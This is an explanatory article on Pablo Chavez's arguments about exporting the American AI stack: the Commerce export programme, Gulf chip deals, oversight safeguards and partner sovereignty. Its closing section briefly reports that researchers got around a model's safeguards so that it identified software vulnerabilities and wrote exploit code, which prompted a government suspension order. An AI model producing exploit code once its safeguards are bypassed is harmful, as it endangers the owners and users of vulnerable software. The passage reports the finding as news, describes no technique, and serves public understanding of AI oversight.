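# Pablo Chavez on exporting the American AI stack

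## The US programme to export AI, and who Pablo Chavez is

Pablo Chavez is a technology policy researcher in Washington who writes about how the United States should sell artificial intelligence to other countries. He argues that the US gains when allies and partners run their AI on American chips, cloud services, models and applications, as long as Washington sets clear rules for access and gives buyers reasons to trust the supply. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies offers a foreign buyer everything it needs to run AI. Chavez, who did not design the programme, supports its aims but doubts some of its methods.

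### The AI stack

"AI stack" is the industry's name for the layers of technology that an AI system needs. *AI Consortia*, a Department of Commerce guide for companies that want to join the programme, lists five layers.

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to give rural clinics a first reading of chest X-rays. The first layer it needs is hardware, which provides computing power. This is a data centre with chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling, which the ministry could own or rent as a cloud service. The second layer is data, meaning the tools that collect X-rays from hospitals, clean up the records and attach radiologists' diagnoses to the images. The third is the AI model, either a large general-purpose one or a smaller one for medical images. A security layer protects the patient records, the model and the machines. The last layer is the application, the program in which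 a nurse uploads an image and reads the result.

The ministry could buy these parts from five suppliers and have its own engineers join them. In a full-stack package, one consortium offers all five layers under a single lead company, and local firms can handle installation, training and repairs. Under such a package, the American companies might build, own and run the data centre, or the ministry might own it and license only the software. If the supplier leaves, the ministry can keep the clinics running if it owns the data centre and holds a copy of the model, but probably not if it rents everything.

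### Chavez's career and "digital solidarity"

Chavez has worked on technology policy in government, in industry and at think tanks. The fullest account of his career is *Pablo Chavez*, his staff profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He was senior counsel to the US Senate Commerce Committee and then chief counsel to Senator John McCain. He then joined Google as a senior director of public policy, and in 2014 moved to LinkedIn, where he founded the public policy function. After Microsoft bought LinkedIn, he became Microsoft's general manager for US public policy. He returned to Google from 2018 to 2022 to lead the cloud division's global public policy and government relations team, where his work included digital sovereignty. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

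He also has business interests in the field, which both think tanks disclose. According to CNAS, he advises corporations and other organisations on technology policy and strategy, mainly on AI and cloud computing. CSET's profile, *Pablo Chavez*, describes his clients as "leading corporations and nonprofit organizations", but neither profile names them. *The Case for Digital Solidarity*, an episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up, introduces him as the founder of the firm Tech Policy Solutions.

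The podcast's title refers to an idea that Chavez (2022) proposed in *Toward Digital Solidarity* as an alternative to "digital sovereignty". Supporters of digital sovereignty believe that a state must control the digital technology its economy and security depend on. Chavez thought the term worked better as a slogan than as a strategy, but he took the worries behind it seriously. The author's note under the article lists his past posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft.

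His main example was France. To earn the French government's "Trusted Cloud" label, which covers sales to the public sector and critical industries, a cloud provider had to pass a strict security certification, keep its servers in France and be European-owned. France's cybersecurity agency later capped non-EU shareholdings at 39 percent. Microsoft and Google responded by working with French partners. Orange and Capgemini would own a new company that licensed Microsoft's technology, and Thales would hold the majority of one that used Google's. Chavez warned that these arrangements add costs, and that closing the market further would hurt European software companies, many of which build on American clouds. He cited a KPMG estimate that the European cloud market would be worth 560 billion euros by 2030, about half of it in software services that European firms could sell.

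Under digital solidarity, open and democratic countries would rely on one another's technology under shared rules, with enough competition among suppliers that no country is locked into depending on another. A French rule that servers must be in France would expand to allow servers in any participating country, because all of them would have agreed to the same security and privacy standards. Chavez also asked Washington for concessions. He wanted a US-EU agreement limiting American police access to cloud data, so that investigators would normally approach a large European company or government agency directly rather than its cloud provider. European officials were also discussing what would happen if US sanctions cut their banks off from American cloud services. Chavez proposed frank talks about that risk, and technical standards that let customers move their data and software to another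 provider. The article already contains much of what he later asks of the export programme.

In 2024 the State Department made digital solidarity the focus of its International Cyberspace and Digital Strategy. Chavez first promoted the idea, according to Lawfare's *Pablo Chavez on Digital Solidarity*, a podcast episode about the strategy. *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024), a response to Secretary of State Antony Blinken's use of the term, called for a narrower technological competition and more willingness to work with China on standards. The phrase seems to have lost favour in Washington since then, given that the researcher Arindrajit Basu urged the United States to "re-embrace" it in a Carnegie Endowment (2026) collection.

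### The administration's case for exports

The Biden administration tried to protect the American lead in AI mainly by controlling exports of advanced chips. That effort culminated in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a proposed set of worldwide rules on access to computing power that angered allies and partners (CNAS, 2025). Trump withdrew the framework and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. On 23 July 2025, he released an AI Action Plan and signed an order on exports.

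The third of the plan's three pillars is international. The White House's summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, says the United States leads the world in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and should turn that lead into "an enduring global alliance". The full text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), argues that if the United States does not meet other countries' demand for AI, they will turn to its rivals, which would be "an unforced error". It also argues that American sales keep allies from becoming dependent on an adversary's technology. The offer is therefore open to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance".

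The same pillar also recommends stricter enforcement of chip controls, including features that verify where a chip is. The plan says allies should adopt US controls, and it proposes tariffs and other penalties for those that sell adversaries technology that American companies may not sell them. A country that joins the alliance gets access to American technology but also comes under pressure to restrict its own trade.

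The stated policy of Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is to extend American leadership and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The administration also wants other countries to adopt American standards and ways of governing AI along with the products. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the White House argues that the programme will also promote growth at home and support US businesses, including small ones. When the programme opened to applicants in April 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) quoted the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". Chavez takes "sovereign" here to mean that the buyer controls how it uses American technology.

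Analysts often explain the policy by pointing to Huawei, the Chinese company whose telephone networks spread through much of the developing world, though neither the order nor the plan's section on exports names it. In *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race* (2025), a collection of expert reactions from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Erin Murphy wrote that the United States had failed to offer competitive alternatives to the cheap devices, networks and services of Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. In the same collection, Matt Pearl noted that the July documents rarely mention China, but he had no doubt that the packages were a response to it. Supporters outside government are more direct. The America First Policy Institute titled its paper on the programme *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow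 Our Economy, and Beat China*.

Murphy says American suppliers fell short on price, so price matters a great deal if Huawei is the precedent. The order's tools for lowering a buyer's costs are federal loans, guarantees, investment and insurance. Navin Girishankar, also of CSIS, thought the financing was too small to compete with China in emerging markets.

### How the programme works

Commerce began by asking the public 28 questions in the Federal Register (2025) in October 2025, and received 238 comments. It asked whether foreign companies, such as a country's "national champion", should be allowed to take part, and whether to create a "trusted partner" status for some countries or firms. It also asked about the merits of choosing many consortia or few.

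In March 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium keeps a standing offer covering all five layers and can apply without a buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one foreign deal and supplies only the layers the deal requires. The first call for proposals, open from 1 April to 30 June, was for pre-set consortia, and its rules are in the Federal Register (2026).

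Each consortium needs an "anchor member", a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States, which submits the proposal and is responsible for it. The largest supplier in each layer, by value, must also be a member. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or be majority-owned by such a country or its nationals. Other rules differ by layer.

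| Layer | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Commerce presumes that a package meets its content test if at least 51% of the hardware's value is US content. The largest supplier is normally American. |
| Models | Americans must hold at least 51% of the ownership and control of the company that owns the model. |
| Data, security and applications | Companies from any country may supply these, except countries of concern. |

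A separate rule covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American-owned company can include a foreign open-weight model in its package if the company deploys, secures and supports it. A French model could qualify this way, but a Chinese one could not, no matter who deployed it.

Commerce adopted a narrow version of the national champions idea. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the model, but only in packages for its home country and only if the Commerce Secretary finds that this serves the US national interest. A Japanese developer could therefore provide the model in a package for Japan but not in one for Indonesia, and the anchor member would still be American. The call does not include a "trusted partner" status.

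Commerce approves any eligible proposal it finds to be in the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. It uses no scoring formula and sets no limit on the number of winners. It considers compliance with the rules, the aims of the executive order, national security risks, and cybersecurity, including consistency with American standards. An applicant must name its target markets and the foreign competition there. Its case is generally stronger where US support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, but Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market, including one where American companies already sell well.

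The call drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce had planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 days after that, so the last applicants were due a decision by about 19 September. It announced 33 consortia in mid-November, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), and said that on-demand applications would open on 30 November. By then it had changed "AI" in the programme's name to "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

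Approval, which Commerce calls designation, puts a package on a list that US officials show to foreign buyers. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign governments, diplomatic advocacy for particular deals, and faster review of its export licence applications. Matthew Borman, another of the CSIS experts, asked in July 2025 whether a consortium would still need licences once the government had approved its package. It does. Designation does not guarantee licences, financing, advocacy or a contract, and Commerce can still back a competitor.

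The rules offer less financial support than the order seemed to. Trump told the agencies concerned to deploy their loans, guarantees and insurance for these packages "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Under the 2026 call, a designated consortium gets "priority routing" for financing referrals, but each agency then applies its own lending standards, which can be restrictive. The International Development Finance Corporation, the US government's development lender, had a mandate to back commercially viable private projects in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and Murphy pointed out in 2025 that many of those countries have few such projects.

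A health ministry that buys a designated package would deal with companies that the US government has vetted, and its chips might arrive sooner. But the programme's rules give the ministry no assurance that the US government will let the service continue.

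## Chavez's case for exporting American AI under fixed rules

US officials also have doubts about foreign buyers, because they may not know who is using American chips in a foreign data centre or what for. Chavez addresses this problem in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief CSET published in 2025, three months after Trump's order. He supports the exports but wants published rules and closer supervision than most of the first big deals had.

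Chavez first argues that a government that builds its data centres around American chips and cloud services leaves less room for China's Huawei, and he expects the reliance to last. The sales also earn money for American companies, and in the Gulf they attract investment into AI projects in the United States. He also sees the exports as a source of influence, calling them "programmable soft power" because the supplier can build rules into systems that a country comes to rely on. For instance, an American company that runs a foreign cloud can screen its customers and keep records of what they do.

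Nvidia earns the same revenue from a chip whether or not anyone inspects the data centre afterwards, but Washington can hardly influence how a system is used if it cannot inspect it. Chavez warns that without oversight, the exports may be "technically American, but strategically unaligned" and could harm US interests.

### Four deals in the Gulf

Chavez built his argument on four deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both governments can commit billions of dollars within months. He cautions that democracies, with their legislatures and budget limits, may not be able to follow this model. The Emirati partner is G42, an AI company that the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, controls. The Saudi partner is HUMAIN, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The table shows the deals as of October 2025.

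| Deal | Who owns the site | Who runs the AI systems | Oversight beyond ordinary export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (2024): Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42, which moves its AI services to Microsoft's cloud | G42 | Microsoft | An agreement between the two companies |
| Stargate UAE (2025): a planned campus with a first phase of 1 gigawatt | G42 | American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle (expected) | A US–UAE government partnership, with few published details |
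| AWS–HUMAIN (2025): an "AI Zone" costing over $5 billion | Not disclosed | Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the cloud; HUMAIN builds and runs Saudi models | None announced |
| NVIDIA–HUMAIN (2025): 18,000 chips to start with, and a goal of hundreds of thousands | HUMAIN (expected) | HUMAIN | None announced |

Microsoft works inside G42's data centres every day and can notice changes. Nvidia supplies chips and software to HUMAIN, which then runs the site itself. Chavez considers the HUMAIN arrangement the most likely to diverge from American aims.

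The Microsoft deal rests on an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, although both governments had a say in the negotiations. The companies promise to obey US export law, raise security standards and keep Microsoft's technology from unauthorised users. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. The text is secret, but Microsoft has said that G42 would check customers' identities to keep out Chinese entities. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault" that would isolate the chips and the models' trained parameters from the rest of the site.

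The agreement seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, not the data centres that G42 builds with other suppliers. G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, but Chavez describes these as voluntary decisions, so Microsoft may have no contractual remedy if G42 reverses them. Microsoft is responsible for enforcing the terms, but it is also G42's shareholder and supplier and has its own business to protect.

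### The deals since October 2025

When the brief appeared, Washington had reportedly not yet approved advanced chips for Stargate UAE, and nobody had disclosed a licence for HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips. A preliminary agreement with the UAE reportedly allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's newest chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require usage records and American inspections.

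Commerce has since dropped the licence requirement for the main Emirati buyers of advanced AI chips. Its rule of 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register, exempts UAE government agencies and two local companies, which the law firm Steptoe identifies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, have the same exemption, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Other buyers in the UAE still need licences. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status.

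The rule sets no public ceiling on quantities, as Mattone (2026) notes in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. A company that needs no licence has no licence conditions to meet, so any duty to keep records or admit inspectors would have to come from the government agreement or the company's approval. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what the United States had received in return. Commerce cited the UAE's export controls and its support in the war with Iran. The UAE had also agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The July rule does not help the two Saudi deals.

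In March 2026, Iranian attacks during the war damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters' sources expected the UAE to spread its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings. That would give inspectors more places to visit. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, was still going ahead near an air base that hosts American troops, and its first 200 megawatts were due online in 2026. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Chavez does not include physical attack in his list of risks.

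### Drift and five other risks

Several of his six risks follow from the table. The host country usually owns the land and buildings, so its law may override the influence an American operator expected to have. Enforcement is also weak. Trump's order tells a group of agencies to coordinate diplomacy and finance for AI exports, but makes nobody responsible for monitoring how foreign operators use the exported technology. Washington can revoke a licence after something has gone wrong, but doing so is expensive and politically difficult.

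Chavez also worries about leakage, in which someone diverts chips, copies a model's parameters or gains access through an intermediary. Even if nothing leaks, a host country can train models out of American sight and set its own rules for data or military use. Because each deal has different terms, other governments struggle to tell why Washington trusts one country with advanced chips and restricts another.

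The United States can also become dependent on the Gulf if Gulf money gives investors influence over American companies or officials. The money at stake has grown since Chavez wrote. In November 2026, Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, while the company signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in Abu Dhabi. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule corrupt. Mattone recounts that four days before Trump's inauguration, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. That does not prove that the money bought the rule, but Chavez had warned that foreign capital could steer export decisions.

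Chavez uses "drift" to describe a licensed site gradually moving beyond American supervision. He imagines a Gulf operator that installs 100,000 licensed chips in a national AI data centre. Demand rises, so the operator adds a few thousand chips. Later it expands the power supply and cooling, then puts up another building on the same campus. Each change is small and appears to follow the rules. If every round added 5,000 chips, ten rounds would bring the site to 150,000, 50% more than officials had assessed, without any single step triggering a new review of the whole site.

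Reviewing only the latest 5,000 chips does not show whether a 150,000-chip site is safe to supply. A site that large could train more powerful models than a smaller one, and it would take more work to audit. Chavez therefore wants officials to reassess cumulative growth and add safeguards where necessary, though he does not say at what size.

The July 2026 rule makes the problem harder in the UAE because it lets G42 add chips without a licence, so there may be no original review against which to measure the growth. A November 2026 rule introduces a cumulative test, but only for computing power that goes to certain foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters,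 or a parent company, in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The rule adds together computing power at linked data centres and also counts changes of use after delivery. G42's exemption does not override such controls, but an operator could still double its site without a review if it kept its business with those companies below the limit.

### Who should get access, and on what terms

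Chavez would judge each export by four criteria. The first is strategic alignment, or whether the country's interests fit with those of the United States over the long term. The second is intended use, which distinguishes health services, for example, from mass surveillance or military systems. The third is institutional capacity, or whether the country has laws and agencies that can enforce the safeguards. The fourth is scale, because a very large site can overwhelm ordinary compliance checks.

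Close allies with strong legal systems would get access by default if they met basic conditions, such as excluding Chinese hardware and declaring civilian use. If a country's courts or regulators could not support oversight, Washington would insist on direct contractual control, monitoring while the systems run, and limited access to the most advanced models. It would refuse access if these measures still left a serious risk.

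The UAE's new status only partly fits this scheme. Commerce based the July rule on a military partnership and a working system of export controls, which correspond to alignment and capacity. But the rule also allows the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces to receive AI chips, although Chavez names military use as a potentially unacceptable risk. It also sets no public ceiling, so it does not address scale.

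Chavez would enforce the criteria through three layers of safeguards. One layer, an agreement between governments, would set the outer limits, such as where the technology may go and how much computing power a country may install. He wants a standard text for many countries, with room for local provisions, so that diplomats don't have to draft each agreement from the beginning.

The next layer is the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which dates from 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, uses it to approve foreign data centres in advance. An approved site can receive chips under standing rules, and in return it accepts American audits and inspections and reports on how it uses the chips. The programme is voluntary, and as of October 2025 no Gulf operator appeared to have joined. Chavez suggests that governments may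 prefer special deals, or that the requirements are too demanding. He would consider making VEU status compulsory for very large sites and riskier partners, while simplifying the paperwork. He concedes that even then, Washington would not necessarily know how an operator divides up its computing power or trains its models.

Contracts between companies form the third layer, with the Microsoft–G42 agreement as the model. They can settle practical matters, such as who may enter a server room or log in to a system. The importance of each layer depends on the deal. When an American company runs the cloud, its contract can set many of the rules. HUMAIN will run its Nvidia chips itself, so a government agreement and VEU status would matter more for that deal, which had neither in October 2025.

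For close allies, Chavez proposes VEU schemes that the two governments run together. The ally would help write the security standards and help enforce them, perhaps starting with a pilot. He thinks this would suit European governments that resent Washington acting as sole gatekeeper. Apart from this, nearly all the duties in his three layers fall on the buyer. His later article, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, discusses what buyers want from Washington.

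The plan needs many more officials, and Chavez asks for more licensing and technical staff at BIS and AI officers at important embassies. He cites a 2008 audit of an earlier VEU programme for China. The US Government Accountability Office found that Commerce had no agreement with Beijing on site visits and no standard procedure for inspections, and it recommended halting the programme until Commerce could run it properly. BIS has since moved away from what Chavez wants, with layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

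His last proposal is an AI Cooperation Forum, which he first put forward in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024). In that version, allies would meet regularly, share what they had learned about building national AI systems, and invest in joint projects. The 2025 version puts more weight on speed, with members starting projects under basic safeguards and adding others later. Chavez notes that China's premier proposed a similar international body in July 2025.

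### The contrast with the AI Diffusion Rule

Chavez would judge each export, whereas the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. Most of the world was in between, with a limit of 50,000 chips per country that could double under a security agreement, according to China Observers.

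The middle group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025) found the criteria for the top group unclear. Two European commissioners protested in a statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk" (Fortune, 2025).

Chavez was prepared to work with the tiers. On 29 January 2025, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) published an article he wrote with its chief of staff, Matthew Eitel. They argued that if Trump kept the rule, he should move Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to the top tier and announce it at the Munich Security Conference. All four had strong security ties with the United States and had promised to prevent diversion. If Washington had real security concerns about these countries, it should state those concerns publicly and tell the four governments what standard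 they had to meet.

By October Chavez wanted to replace the tiers with criteria that could distinguish between two projects in the same country, or give a government better access as its institutions improved. But under a tier system, a government at least knows what access it has. Chavez does not say how officials should weigh the criteria, so a country with strong institutions but doubtful alignment could not predict what access it would get. Unless Commerce published its reasoning, his framework could end up as opaque as the rule he criticised.

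Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and formally removed most of it in November 2026, but it still uses country lists. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster reports that this time Commerce gave a reason, which was the risk of diversion.

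### Leakage and delay

Some critics doubt that any conditions can contain the technology once it is abroad. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf states could turn American AI to surveillance, repression or military use. Host governments could also return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips, according to a Just Security analysis of the Gulf deals. Mattone recounts a Financial Times report on a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory.

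Chavez accepts that safeguards will reduce leakage without ending it, but argues that refusing to export would be worse because China would take the markets and the influence. That argument depends on whether China can supply what the United States withholds. In early 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* put Huawei at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and judged that it could not fill the gap in the short term. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* likewise said that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale. On that evidence, the Gulf states had few alternatives and Washington could have held out for stricter terms, though the argument for selling quickly grows stronger as Chinese chips improve.

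American policy towards China has also changed how much leakage would matter. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that Commerce would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and replaced it with case-by-case review. A diverted H200 matters less if Chinese companies can buy one legally. However, Stargate UAE and HUMAIN plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than those the revised policy covers.

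The opposite complaint is that conditions drive buyers away. Muzikarova (2025) argued that Central and Eastern Europeans might look to China if they could not rely on the United States for chips. Chavez largely agrees that this is a danger. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu "do not wait for U.S. decision-making", he writes, and a perfect framework is useless if it arrives after they have won the market. To save time, he proposes default access for close allies, standard agreements and a simpler VEU process. For everyone else, he would begin with workable safeguards and strengthen them as the partnership matures.

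That last step is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Washington has the most leverage before the chips leave. Once they are installed in a building that the host owns, Washington can withhold later shipments or revoke licences, but Chavez regards revocation as a damaging last resort. A buyer that has accepted lenient terms has little reason to accept stricter ones, unless it still needs more chips or the first contract already commits it to them. Checks before shipment avoid this problem, but they take time and staff that BIS lacks. The US and UAE governments were still negotiating security conditions months after Trump announced the UAE campus in May 2025, which delayed the chips. By July 2026 the main buyers no longer needed a licence.

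## What partner governments want, and the guarantees Chavez says are missing

The safeguards in Chavez's 2025 brief protect the United States from its customers, many of which also want protection from it. In his 2024 study of sovereign AI, Chavez found that governments were mostly trying to manage their dependence on foreign technology, because they could not end it. He compared the result to a Jenga tower, in which a country controls some blocks and gets the rest from abroad. The French state, for example, owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and a French company managed its upgrade for AI, but the upgrade relied on 1,456 Nvidia chips. Singapore trained its first models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, then built the second version on Meta's Llama.

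Australia's national science agency worried that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Sovereign AI*, Chavez described a national model as a "fallback position" for a country in that situation. Such a model would have to keep working if the American one became unavailable, even if it was less capable.

### Control over use, but not over supply

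By February 2026, Chavez thought unease about US policy explained much of the interest in sovereign AI. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, which Lawfare published as an international AI summit opened in New Delhi, lists six motives that recur in the national programmes he follows. Governments want to keep sensitive data under their own law, keep critical services running during a disruption, and have domestic oversight of security and legal compliance. They also hope to build local industry, avoid depending on one supplier, and preserve their languages and cultures.

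An American supplier can meet some of these demands with a better product. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy released a test version of a language model whose answer to "What is National Day?" was 1 October, China's National Day. Chinese training data probably contributed to the mistake, and more Taiwanese data could help correct it. But a better product cannot remove the risk that the US government will change its export rules. Chavez argues that tariff disputes and strained alliances have made governments more worried about that risk.

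The Trump administration uses the phrase "sovereign AI" to describe its own offer. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that American companies would supply "modular AI stack packages" so that countries could develop "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". In August 2025, his office told an Asia-Pacific ministerial meeting that partners could expect "AI sovereignty", along with "data privacy" and "technical customization". At the UN Security Council a month later, it spoke of "sovereign AI ecosystems" that use "secure American technology".

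Chavez calls this a deployment-layer conception of sovereignty. The buyer decides how to set up a system and what rules govern its use. But the chips, cloud and most capable ("frontier") models remain American or under American control, even if a local company builds and runs the data centre. Chavez thinks this will be enough for some countries. The table shows what others might want, and what the administration had publicly offered when he wrote.

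| What a buyer might want | The administration's public position, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control over how it sets up and uses a system | Offered |
| Uninterrupted access to the best American AI | No guarantee; export licensing and policy decisions still apply |
| A right to leave a supplier and keep its systems running | Not mentioned |
| A guarantee that data stays in the country | Not mentioned |
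| Freedom to use non-US models, including Chinese ones | Not mentioned |
| The capacity to train frontier models at home | No general offer, though the administration signalled support for the Gulf states in May 2025 |
| Help with developing its own chips | Not offered |

Kratsios went a little further at the New Delhi summit, where he defined AI sovereignty as "sovereign infrastructure, sovereign data, sovereign models, and sovereign policies" within a country's borders and under its control. In his newsletter post *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* (2026), Chavez notes that Kratsios still did not address whether the United States would keep the technology available.

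Even close partners want the freedom to use other countries' models. G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released a national model in September 2025, a few months after Stargate UAE was announced. The model is based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Chavez calls it the most significant of the national projects based on Qwen. Packages under the export programme cannot include Chinese models.

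### The assurance layer

As a remedy, Chavez proposes an "assurance layer", a set of commitments that would accompany an export deal. He names its main clauses but does not draft them. They are easiest to understand from the viewpoint of a buyer, such as the health ministry that wants an AI system to read chest X-rays.

Non-disruption and suspension terms would specify when Washington or the supplier could interrupt the service. They might limit the grounds to serious breaches, such as diverting chips, and give the ministry notice and time to fix the problem. Without such terms, the ministry cannot know whether an unrelated trade dispute might stop the software in its clinics.

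Exit and portability rights would apply if the relationship broke down or US policy changed. The ministry could retrieve its images and the radiologists' labels in a format another supplier could use. But the right to take its data would not cover a rented model, so it would need a replacement, preferably one it had already tested on X-rays.

The last part of the layer concerns American legal demands for a buyer's data. Chavez wants "clearer process commitments" from Washington but concedes that this exposure "can't easily be engineered away". His example is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. As he explains it, American authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them.

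Suppose an American company stores the ministry's X-rays on a server in the ministry's capital, in a form the company can read. If US investigators obtain a valid order, the company has to hand over the images, even though they are stored outside the United States.

If the ministry encrypts the images before uploading them and keeps the only keys, the company can still receive an order, but it can produce only scrambled files, perhaps with readable records of who logged in and when. An ordinary AI model cannot analyse an encrypted X-ray, though, so someone has to decrypt the image first. If that happens on the company's servers, the company may be able to see it.

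Finally, suppose a domestic company with no American parent runs the data centre and holds the images. The American firm that sold the equipment has no patient files to disclose, and US investigators would normally have to seek help from the country's own authorities. Chavez considers a domestically controlled operator the strongest protection for the most sensitive work. Such an operator reduces the legal exposure but does much less to reduce continuity risk, because the ministry would still need American replacement chips and, if it rents a model from an American company, that company's permission to use it.

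### Partners who build and partners who buy

India is Chavez's main example of partial independence. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme under the electronics and IT ministry, runs a national data platform called AIKosha and allocates subsidised computing power from several providers. It also funds Indian-language models, including BharatGen and models from the company Sarvam AI. American chips and software tools remain central, but the government increasingly decides who gets computing power and for what. If Washington blocked chip sales to India, officials could direct existing chips to the most important services but would struggle to expand capacity.

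The European Union is adding its concerns to its public purchasing rules. Chavez says the "Data & AI sovereignty" objective in the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework ties sovereignty to minimising dependence on non-EU technology. He expects European buyers to give American offers lower scores because they are exposed to US law. A provider might store all its data in Frankfurt and give customers the encryption keys, yet still score badly because its parent company is American.

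Chavez grants that some sovereignty rules are really trade barriers. He wants Washington to satisfy the legitimate demands so that it can contest the rest. The two are hard to separate because one rule can serve both purposes. For example, requiring European ownership reduces exposure to the CLOUD Act and also gives the contract to a European company. The security argument is weakest when the requirement covers data that nobody needs to keep secret.

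Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on the AI supply chain, may offer a different way to reassure partners. Its signatories promise to cooperate on chips, minerals, manufacturing, energy and models, and to reduce "excessive dependencies", which Chavez takes to mean dependence on China. Twenty-four governments had joined by July 2026 (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*).

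Chavez contrasts the declaration with the exports programme, which treats partners as "endpoints for American stacks". A country that produces something American AI companies need has leverage that a country only buying a package lacks, because Washington would put that supply at risk by cutting the producer off. Chavez accepts that many countries cannot become co-producers, and these countries most need clear terms for suspension.

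In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called sovereignty a trap that would leave countries with small copies of last year's technology. He wants them to invent new things inside coalitions such as Pax Silica. Chavez agrees that building everything at home is a fantasy for almost every country. But he says governments have reasons to build infrastructure that may never make a profit, including bargaining power and "a fallback when the normal channel closes".

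### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general release, while only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

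The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its product was safe, but the finding casts doubt on the need for a worldwide shutdown.

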